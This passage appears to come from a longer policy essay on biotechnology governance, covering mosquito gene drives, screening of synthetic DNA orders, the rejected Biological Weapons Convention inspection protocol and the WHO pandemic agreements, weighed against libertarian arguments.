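A gene drive is a stronger candidate because its designers intend it to spread through a wild population. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A drive carries instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA. In the cells that make eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive onto that chromosome. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive, even if it doesn't benefit them.

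If q is the share of gene copies that carry a perfect drive, the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − q)². A drive that starts at 1% reaches about 28% after five generations, 72% after seven and 99% after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 1%. Real drives work less well, because they can weaken the animals that carry them and some animals develop resistance.

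In 2018 Andrea Crisanti's group at Imperial College London introduced a gene drive that makes females sterile into caged populations of the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, a major carrier of malaria in Africa. The populations died out within 7 to 11 generations. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, so delaying gene drives could do far more harm than delaying Golden Rice has.

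A mosquito gene drive raises two of the concerns in Taleb's test, since it would be hard to recall and could spread across a continent. It is less clear that it could cause ruin. It would target one species, or a few close relatives that interbreed, out of more than 3,000 mosquito species, and ecologists don't know of a predator that depends on it alone. A drive against invasive rats on an island could do more damage if a few rats carrying it reached the mainland where the species is native. Some researchers are designing drives that fade after a set number of generations, which would let people stop a drive that would otherwise be permanent.

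Conservationists split over the question in October 2025, when the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and campaign groups, met in Abu Dhabi. Members narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. They instead adopted a policy on synthetic biology, the design of new or altered living things, that calls for precaution and for weighing risks and benefits case by case. The votes don't bind any country. Two months earlier, Burkina Faso's government had shut down Target Malaria, the main African project working towards a gene drive in mosquitoes, soon after the project released modified males that carried no gene drive.

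Governments have also addressed biotechnology under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parent treaty of the Cartagena Protocol. Chauhan (2026), in *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi*, reported that delegates at a preparatory meeting agreed on some points about synthetic biology but not others. In October 2026, the parties adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

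The usual libertarian argument about consent supports oversight here, because a country that released a gene drive would be deciding for its neighbours, and people can't opt out of the local mosquitoes. The Cartagena Protocol gives each country a right to refuse a shipment of modified organisms, but insects can cross borders on their own. When modified organisms may cross a border unintentionally and do significant harm there, the protocol requires the country of release to notify and consult its neighbours, but it does not give them a veto.

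## Checking orders for synthetic DNA

An engineered pandemic would spread through people, nearly all of whom would have no connection with whoever started it. Governments fear that someone could start one with a virus made from synthetic DNA, so they want companies that make DNA to order to check what they are making and who is buying it. These checks are one of the lightest forms of prior approval in biotechnology, and some people who usually oppose prior approval support them.

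### What a supplier checks

A scientist who needs a gene enters its sequence on a supplier's website, and the DNA arrives by post. A supplier that screens orders confirms who the customer is and uses software to compare the sequence with lists of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing on the lists and go straight to production. If an order does match, a specialist examines it and asks the customer for evidence of a legitimate use, so a vaccine laboratory can still buy part of a dangerous virus. If doubts remain, the supplier refuses the order and can report it to the authorities, usually the FBI in the United States.

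Companies began checking orders for synthetic DNA before any government asked them to. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome, altered to be harmless, and had it sent to a house in London. Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened.

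In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed a cheaper standard, under which software would check orders against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. Critics called it weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew it within months. That November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to screen every order, have experts review the matches and keep records for eight years. The American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2015 review found widespread compliance.

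DNA synthesis companies have a respectable record of self-regulation. They wrote a standard before the government did, and they dropped the cheap version under pressure from critics, without being forced to by law.

### From a code to a condition of funding

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made screening a condition of federal research money. The White House announced the resulting rules in April 2024, in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), as a way to manage the risks of AI and "seize its benefits in synthetic biology". From April 2025, scientists with federal life science funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders, but the suppliers themselves would attest that they did so.

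Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025. In May he signed his own, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and add ways to enforce it, and 180 days to produce a strategy for covering buyers who had no federal funding. Neither document had appeared by June 2026. Withdrawing Biden's order had given laboratories no obvious gain in freedom, and Epstein and colleagues found that some academic researchers no longer knew which guidelines applied to them.

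The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that suppliers must now use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check customers and report flagged orders. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

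Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. He also worried that NIST has a lot to do in a short time, without guaranteed funding.

| | Who would have to screen | Status in late 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Issued; fully in force from October 2027 | Loss of research funding for the buyer |
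| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All suppliers selling in the United States | Introduced in January; not passed | Fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
| UK guidance | Suppliers and users | Published in October 2024; voluntary | None |

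PolicyRisk's bill summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, describes the American fines, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the European ones. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsor the Senate bill, and the House has its own bipartisan bill. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

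States have also tried to act. A 2021 bill in Maryland would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day. The state's technology council objected that the matter needed federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. More than five years later, federal law still does not require every supplier to screen orders.

### Why voluntary screening leaks

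If suppliers with 80% of the market screen their orders, a malicious buyer will look for a supplier among the other 20%. He needs only one, so if he knows which companies don't screen, screening by the rest achieves almost nothing. By contrast, most safety measures work well at 80% coverage. Seat belts, for example, provide most of their possible benefit if 80% of drivers wear them.

Suppliers that screen orders pay for protection that everyone shares. SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT, and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, now offer good screening software for free. The expensive part is the specialist who looks into each match. Few suppliers publish what they spend on screening, but if one charges 10 cents a letter, a gene of 1,000 letters sells for $100. If one order in 50 needs an hour of a specialist's time at $100, screening adds an average of $2 to each order, or 2%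 of the price. If the price of DNA falls to 2 cents a letter, the same $2 is 10% of the price. In 2020, suppliers told the government that screening was taking up a growing share of their costs.

A company that skips screening can undercut its competitors, and its price advantage grows as the technology improves. The preamble to the November policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against others that skip safeguards. The policy only partly reduces this advantage because it depends on federal money. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026).

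The gap is wider abroad. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, though some of the others may screen without announcing it. The Biological Weapons Convention leaves such checks to each country's own laws. The most permissive jurisdiction therefore sets the level of protection for all the others, since a virus made under its rules would not stay there. Thierer's view that competition between jurisdictions puts healthy pressure on governments may hold for genetic tests sold by post, but it does not hold for synthetic DNA.

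One partial remedy is secrecy about which suppliers screen orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and enough secrecy that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which ones might let an order through. If 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being refused on his first attempt, and perhaps reported to the FBI.

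Under the new American policy, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers so that scientists know where to buy, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest buyers need that list, but it reduces the uncertainty Sentinel Bio wants to preserve. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of this conflict, at least within one country.

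Screening also has to catch dangerous orders. In 2024 researchers reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders that, in the researchers' view, a careful supplier should have stopped. The IGSC called the study misleading. It said that its members had screened the orders correctly and that the suppliers knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at MIT. That is a reasonable defense of the customer check, but the fact that so many companies could fill these orders while following their own rules suggests that the rules were too weak.

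### Mill's register of poisons

Libertarian arguments about medicine depend on consent, but strangers exposed to a pandemic haven't consented, so the harm to them is an externality. Classical liberals recognised this limit long before DNA synthesis. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered the sale of poisons, which people buy for legitimate reasons but occasionally use to commit murder. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because that would sometimes make legitimate purchases impossible. Instead, he proposed that sellers record the buyer's name and address, the product and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose.

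Mill's register of poison sales is close to the customer check and the eight years of records. Screening goes further because a supplier may refuse a sale. The register relied on the fear of being caught, so it deters a poisoner more than it deters someone who doesn't care about being caught. Catching the person responsible for a pandemic also would not stop the pandemic.

In the book that describes his genetic supermarket, Nozick also argued that people may prohibit activities that put others at risk if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. By that reasoning, the public may require screening but should pay for some of it. Free screening software and a government-maintained list of dangerous sequences are small steps toward sharing the cost.

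### Liability, insurance and certification

Many libertarians would hold suppliers responsible for harm but still object to a mandate. They could instead support strict liability, under which a supplier pays for any harm its DNA causes, even if it was careful. Each company would then look for the cheapest way to avoid causing harm, and no regulator would need to know what that was. This often works well for ordinary accidents.

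Legal liability gives a supplier too little reason to screen orders when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose screening costs a supplier $1 million a year and reduces the annual chance that its DNA causes a pandemic from ten in a million to one in a million. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Removing a nine-in-a-million chance of such a loss is worth $144 million a year, so society should want the screening. But a supplier with $400 million in assets can't lose more than $400 million. To its owners, the same reduction in risk is worth only $3,600 a year, so they would save money by not screening. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

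Compulsory insurance increases the sum at stake, and an insurer can demand screening as a condition of cover, but the increase is far too small. With a $1 billion policy, screening would save the insurer an expected $9,000 a year. The policy would have to cover about $111 billion for the saving to match the $1 million cost of screening. No supplier could buy that much cover, and the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have well under $1 trillion in total capital. Próspera's insurer has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

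American nuclear power is the closest precedent. Under a 1957 law, reactor operators must insure each site privately, now for about $500 million, and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide around $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. Reactors also need licences, so the insurance supplements prior approval.

Victims would also have to trace the pathogen to a particular order from a particular supplier, which could be hard to prove, since scientists and governments still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. A better version of liability would fine suppliers that fail a test order, before anyone is hurt. This would punish bad results while leaving companies free to choose their methods. But it would require an authority to set the tests and collect the fines, so it would resemble the Senate bill, which combines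 audits with civil penalties.

Private certification is the alternative that the industry has tried. Certification works when buyers want what the certificate promises. A hospital, for example, prefers certified equipment because it wants to protect patients from electric shocks. But honest buyers of synthetic DNA gain little from a supplier's certificate, and dangerous buyers would rather use a supplier without one. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium can expel a member that doesn't screen orders properly, but it can't stop that company from selling DNA.

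### AI and the 153 novices

AI could increase the risk by helping people design dangerous sequences or by teaching them how to do laboratory work. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft, two DNA suppliers and IBBIS reported that some screening tools missed harmful sequences that AI had redesigned. The team then helped develop a software patch, and in a second test the tools flagged all but 3% of the redesigned sequences. Mehta and Hopkins conclude that standards should depend more on what a sequence can do and less on whether it resembles an entry on a list. The episode is also an argument against writing technical details into a statute, since Congress could not have updated one so quickly.

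The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI chatbots or with only the internet. The participants attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the set (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance.

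The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. About 94% of the participants failed to complete the set of tasks, with or without AI. This supports the long-standing argument, made by people who doubt the danger, that biology depends on skills nobody can learn from a screen.

The trial could easily have missed a large effect from AI, because so few participants in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. So AI may have hindered the novices slightly or helped them a great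 deal.

The trial also tested beginners, but someone with a biology degree who lacks one particular skill may be more worrying. The models are now more than a year out of date. If later models teach laboratory work better, lack of skill will stop fewer people, and controlling access to the materials will matter more.

### Deregulators who want a mandate

The Trump administration has been more eager to cut AI regulation than almost any other government, yet its July 2025 AI Action Plan kept DNA screening as a priority. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supports a universal screening requirement in *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Two prominent companies, Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, have endorsed screening bills. Technologists joined biologists and former White House officials in signing GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026),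 which called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

Their position is consistent with techno-libertarian principles, or at least with Thierer's, since he makes exceptions for some catastrophic harms. He would also want a cost-benefit analysis, and the lack of a reliable probability matters less than usual here. Suppose buyers worldwide spend $5 billion a year on synthetic DNA and screening adds 5%, or $250 million. If a pandemic causes $16 trillion in losses, screening pays for itself by preventing one every 64,000 years. The same reasoning could justify almost any cheap rule that someone had linked to a pandemic, but it is more persuasive for screening because there is a plausible account of how checking orders would stop an attack.

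Commercial interest plays a part too. AEI argues that companies meeting American standards would gain a competitive advantage, while those that refused would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. A suspicious libertarian would conclude that the industry wants rules that burden its rivals. Mehta and Hopkins also warn of this risk, because large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones. They hope outside screening services will help small suppliers keep up, but they also want tax incentives and export credits for the American firms that provide these services. A libertarian could reject these subsidies and still accept the mandate.

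American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign suppliers that want their business would have to screen as well. Mehta and Hopkins think this could spread screening without a treaty. That should appeal to people who fear global governance, but it would not reach suppliers without American customers, which are the ones a malicious buyer would look for.

Some biosecurity experts and researchers consider screening requirements mostly for show, because universities already oversee dangerous research. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports screening but calls it one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural outbreak.

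Secrecy is a harder problem, because a complete public list of dangerous sequences could help attackers, so officials have reason to keep parts of it confidential. Outsiders then can't check whether the list has grown to include harmless genes, and Andreessen complains about unaccountable experts having this sort of power. Publishing the criteria would help, because scientists can dispute them without seeing the list, as they did with the 2024 framework. It first covered every sequence found only in a regulated pathogen, but after scientists objected, officials narrowed it to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Companies also worry that screening their orders will reveal what they are developing. SecureDNA's software addresses this by comparing orders with its database in encrypted form.

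Hobbyists and independent scientists have the strongest complaint. IGSC members sell DNA from regulated pathogens only to legitimate laboratories in government, universities, non-profits and industry. This rule will probably never affect someone who makes bacteria glow in a garage, but a self-employed biologist with a good reason to study a toxin gene might be unable to buy it anywhere. Under the 2010 guidance, customers without an institution could offer references instead. Commenters also asked for a way to appeal refused orders, but the government declined because companies were already free to turn down customers for many reasons. That was fair while screening was voluntary and a refused customer could try another supplier. If screening became mandatory for every supplier, they might all refuse for the same reason, and Congress should then give the customer someone to appeal to.

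## Bioweapons inspections and pandemic rules: agreements the United States declined

Checking DNA orders may stop a lone buyer, but it won't stop a government that can make its own DNA for a biological weapon, or prevent a natural outbreak. Governments have tried to reduce both dangers through binding international rules. The United States rejected an inspection system for biological weapons in 2001 and new pandemic rules in 2025. Techno-libertarians had little to do with either decision, although some of the U.S. objections overlap with theirs.

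### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological agents according to their purpose, so a country may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat until 1992.

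In 1994 the convention's members set up a group to strengthen the treaty, and about 55 countries then negotiated an inspection protocol. By 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned a heavily disputed draft into a 218-page compromise with four main measures.

| Measure | What would trigger it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Due every year | Only the most relevant sites, such as biodefence and maximum-containment laboratories |
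| Random visits | Selection by lot from the declared sites | At most seven per country a year, each with up to four visitors for two days |
| Clarification visits | A doubt about a declaration that letters and a meeting had not settled | Site could protect trade and defence secrets |
| Investigations | An accusation about a site or a suspicious outbreak | Likely to be extremely rare |

Most European countries would have declared a few dozen sites each. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), a defence of the draft by three British academics, assumed 2,500 sites worldwide and calculated that inspectors would visit 3.6% of them at random each year. That is 90 visits a year, or one per site about every 28 years.

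### Would inspectors have caught a cheat?

More than 50 countries had endorsed Tóth's text by 25 July 2001, when the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support it, even with changes. He mainly argued that the draft copied the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit a limited number of recognisable factories. Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of potentially relevant biological sites. Inspectors would therefore visit a random sample of an incomplete list, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

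Biological material is also much harder to account for than chemicals. In the Commerce Department presentation *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, Brown (2021) points out that an *E. coli* cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 15 minutes. With enough food, one cell could become a gram of bacteria in ten hours, so an inspector would learn very little by weighing the contents of a freezer.

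Mahley was largely right about random visits. A declared site with a weapons programme would have had a 31% chance of a random visit within ten years. If the visitors had a one-in-five chance of noticing something wrong, the chance of exposure over the decade would have been about 7%, and zero at an undeclared site.

Supporters of the protocol replied that nobody expected random visits to do this alone. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an editorial in the CBW Conventions Bulletin, said the aim was to make a government less certain it could hide a programme. Pearson and colleagues complained that Mahley never compared the protocol with the existing convention, under which other countries could rely only on press reports, intelligence and patchy voluntary declarations.

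The best argument for the protocol was its provision for investigations. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the United States could ask Moscow for an explanation but had no right to send anyone to look. Even Mahley, in *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), said investigations of specific suspicions might have had some value, though not within this protocol. He also complained that some countries wanted to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks. It's fair to ask why Washington didn't propose a smaller treaty built around declarations and investigations, though countries that disliked investigations might have refused to sign it.

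### Trade secrets and defence secrets

The drug industry's main trade association accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected cheats, but it opposed visits to companies that nobody had accused. Brown quotes a letter in which the heads of the pharmaceutical, biotechnology and animal-health associations called clarification visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" that endangered companies' research and business. Mahley said a visitor might learn a factory's capacity, which reveals how much the company expects to sell, and the arrangement of its equipment, which may be why it can produce more cheaply than its rivals.

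The burden would have been small. Pearson and colleagues noted that the whole country would have had seven visits a year, compared with about 22,000 FDA inspections. But FDA inspectors work for the companies' own government, whereas an international team might include citizens of a competitor's country. Pearson and colleagues also listed 11 practice visits, in countries including Britain, Switzerland and Iran, and concluded that the risk to secrets was minimal. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that chemical inspections had not exposed sensitive information and that he was confident of achieving equal protection in biology.

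According to Brown, during an American trial visit to a government-owned site, the visitors picked up a limited amount of proprietary information, found it "almost impossible" to show that the site was innocent, and grew more suspicious of the areas they could not enter. An inspection can prove less when a company hides more of its site to protect its business.

This makes it harder to say whether lobbying killed the protocol. Mahley denied that it did, and the government does seem mostly responsible, having turned companies against inspections by mishandling a 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant. But the industry's demands for limits on access weakened the proposed inspections, and officials then rejected them partly because they were weak. Some industry scientists thought the conflict could be solved. CSIS (2004), a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen senior people from the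 industry to plan trial inspections that would protect trade secrets.

The government also had secrets to protect. Mahley said that the United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks and therefore the most to lose. That September the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government considered this defensive and legal, but foreign inspectors might have found it hard to distinguish from an offensive weapons programme.

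Twenty-five years later, the convention still has no inspectors. A working group has been discussing seven topics, including compliance and verification, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that the group made progress in August on a body to review new science, but had only five negotiating days left. In a message to its December meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

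The American position has also become less predictable. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and develop an AI verification system. He didn't explain how the system would deal with undeclared sites.

### What the pandemic rules would bind countries to do

Two months before that speech, the same administration rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's binding rules on outbreaks. Since 2007 the regulations have required countries to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying an event that might become an international emergency. The amendments, which members adopted by consensus in 2024, include a new "pandemic emergency" category for the most serious threats (RNZ, 2025).

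Kennedy and Rubio, the American health secretary and secretary of state, rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The health department's announcement, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claimed that the amendments would let the WHO "order global lockdowns". Experts quoted in FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called this "entirely untrue". The WHO could still only give advice, which many governments ignored during Covid-19. The regulations also recognise each country's "sovereign right to legislate and to implement legislation" on health.

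Kennedy and Rubio had a better complaint about procedure, which was that the amendments would have bound the United States without a Senate vote unless it objected in time. The country accepted that procedure when it joined the WHO in 1948, but a voter could reasonably want Congress to approve new international duties before they apply. Italy rejected the amendments at the same time.

The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty. A committee of the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, approved it on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. The United States had already left the negotiations. The agreement is more explicit about sovereignty than the regulations are. It denies the WHO's staff "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies, and it lists travel bans,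 vaccine mandates and lockdowns among the measures they can't impose.

On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. In *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization*, Rubio and Kennedy (2026) said the country was freeing itself from the organisation's constraints, and blamed the WHO for failures during Covid-19.

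### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which would place the heaviest demands on companies, is unfinished. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and, in return, get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

The idea grew out of a dispute over bird flu. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from the H5N1 strain than any other country, stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's laboratories. An Australian company had used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians could not have afforded. Withholding the samples was dangerous to everyone, but Indonesia had a legitimate complaint. In 2011 WHO members agreed on an exchange for pandemic flu, and the new annex would extend the principle to other diseases.

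Under the agreement, manufacturers that join the scheme would sign contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each would aim to make 20% of its output available to the WHO as it is produced, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at an affordable price. If a company could sell every dose for $20, but donated 10 of every 100 doses to the WHO and sold it another 10 for $7 each, it would earn $1,670 instead of $2,000, a loss of 16.5%. The loss would be smaller if rich countries ran out of willing buyers, as they eventually did for Covid-19 vaccines.

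The serious version of the innovation objection is that a company that expects a lower price in an emergency has less reason to invest beforehand. Governments can offset this by paying for research and ordering doses in advance, as they did in 2020. Companies would join the scheme by contract, so it isn't confiscation.

Contracts create a different problem, because a company may not need a physical sample. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna and American government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days later. If anyone can download a sequence anonymously, a company can make the vaccine without joining the scheme, but requiring registration and a contract might delay the next design. A techno-libertarian would choose open publication, which is probably right for speed but would leave the country that found the virus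 with no claim on the vaccine.

The negotiators have not settled these questions. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that September's talks covered the role of laboratories and sequence databases, and even which pathogens should count. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan, who writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for poorer countries. But in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), a negotiator of the original text warned against losing momentum.

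Members missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat, joined the leadership of the talks in November. Members now aim to finish by the assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026). Countries can't sign the Pandemic Agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

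### Sovereignty, property and fear of a global authority

Opponents of these agreements tend to run three objections together, and they conflict more than is usually noticed.

Kennedy and Rubio relied mainly on sovereignty. In their joint statement, published by HHS, they said that Americans should decide health policy, not "unelected global actors". Their argument concerns which government should decide, and it places no limit on what that government may do. China's government was exercising its sovereignty when it sealed people in their homes in 2022. A libertarian who opposes lockdowns should object to one imposed by Congress or a state governor as strongly as to one imposed by an international body.

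Drug companies object on grounds of property and innovation. Their associations made that case in 2001, and David Reddy, who heads their international federation, made a similar one about the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, calling intellectual property protection and legal certainty essential to investment in risky research. He did not oppose having an agreement, and companies generally prefer one set of rules to 190 different ones.

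The third objection, and the closest to Thiel's worry about a world state, is fear of a global authority that nobody can escape. The claim about global lockdowns appealed to this fear. So did Kennedy's statement, reported in The Hill's *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations*, that the amendments opened the door to "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship". The WHO is a poor example of such an authority, because it can't compel a member to admit its investigators and the United States left it by giving a year's notice. The fear isn't absurd, though, since a future treaty could give the WHO real powers.

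Techno-libertarians contributed little to these decisions. Thiel was running PayPal when Mahley spoke in Geneva. Andreessen criticises many institutions in his manifesto but doesn't mention the WHO. Elon Musk wrote in March 2023 that countries "should not cede authority" to the organisation, and its director-general replied that they weren't. But Trump had first given notice of withdrawal in 2020, well before most of his supporters in the technology industry backed him. Nationalists and drug companies had their own reasons for opposing the agreements, and would probably have done so without techno-libertarian arguments.

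### The lowest dyke

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island called Anarchia, where each citizen builds a dyke along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so the height of the others hardly matters. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good. Developing a vaccine is a "best-shot" good, because one success anywhere can serve everyone. Techno-libertarian arguments work best for best-shot goods, where it makes sense to let many people try and reward the winner.

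Global disease surveillance depends heavily on the country that is slowest to detect an outbreak. Suppose a new disease is equally likely to emerge in any of ten countries, and that cases double every four days. Nine countries would detect it after one week, when each original case had become about 3.4, and the tenth after four weeks, when each had become 128. On average, the outbreak would have grown about 16-fold before detection. Instantaneous detection in the nine faster countries would reduce that average by only 13%, while cutting the slowest country's detection time to two weeks would reduce it by 74%.

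Hirshleifer's theory supports voluntary action more than one might expect. With most shared goods, people are tempted to let others pay. But on Anarchia each citizen has good reason to match the lowest dyke, and if a neighbour is too poor to build one, the richer islanders gain by helping. A wealthy country therefore has a selfish reason to pay for laboratories in a poor one. In 2022 the World Bank and the WHO estimated that preparing for pandemics would take about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding. If Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, the country could provide all of that funding alone and still gain by preventing one such pandemic every 1,500 years.

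A voluntary fund at the World Bank attracted roughly $3 billion in pledges over its first three years, a fraction of what was needed. Donors, too, are tempted to free-ride, because each rich country can hope that another will pay to protect the poorer ones. The 2024 amendments to the international rules created a mechanism to coordinate funding but did not oblige any government to contribute a particular sum. The rules also require countries to report outbreaks, but that duty is no use to a country without the laboratories to identify them.

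The Trump administration's alternative is to deal with countries one at a time. In September 2025 it announced a strategy of direct health agreements, and it signed the first with Kenya that December. This approach has advantages because it comes with money, and a donor can stop paying a partner that hides an outbreak, which the WHO can't do. It works less well for countries that don't need American aid or don't trust Washington, including China, where Covid-19 began. Other countries would also depend on the United States to pass on what it learned. Within about a week of the Kenya signing, a Kenyan court suspended the parts of the agreement that covered the transfer of health data, pending a privacy challenge.

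Poorer countries complain that both kinds of arrangement mainly serve richer ones. They have to watch for diseases that frighten Europe and America, often with money they would rather spend on malaria or childbirth, and in 2021 they waited months for vaccines while rich countries bought more than they could use. They made similar complaints in the weapons talks. Mahley quoted a delegate who said that commercial secrets concerned only "a few advanced countries", and others wanted to end export controls that kept biological equipment from them. NTI found that delegations were still arguing about such controls in August 2026.

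Reporting an outbreak can also hurt the country that reports it. Pearson and colleagues warned in 2001 against using compulsory disease reports to look for treaty violations, because governments that feared punishment would stop reporting. Countries can suffer even when nobody accuses them of a violation. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19 and promptly told the world, and dozens of countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days. The health regulations already required governments to justify such restrictions with scientific evidence, but nobody could enforce this requirement. A bilateral agreement might have protected South Africa from an American flight ban, but not from a European one.

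## World government as a safeguard: Bostrom's proposal and Thiel's reply

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, asked what would happen if someone invented a weapon too dangerous to be contained by arrangements as weak as the WHO's rules and the Biological Weapons Convention. He concluded that only intensive policing and strong global governance could protect civilisation against every weapon of that kind, though he did not recommend them. Peter Thiel has since argued that people should fear these measures more than they do.

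### The urn of inventions

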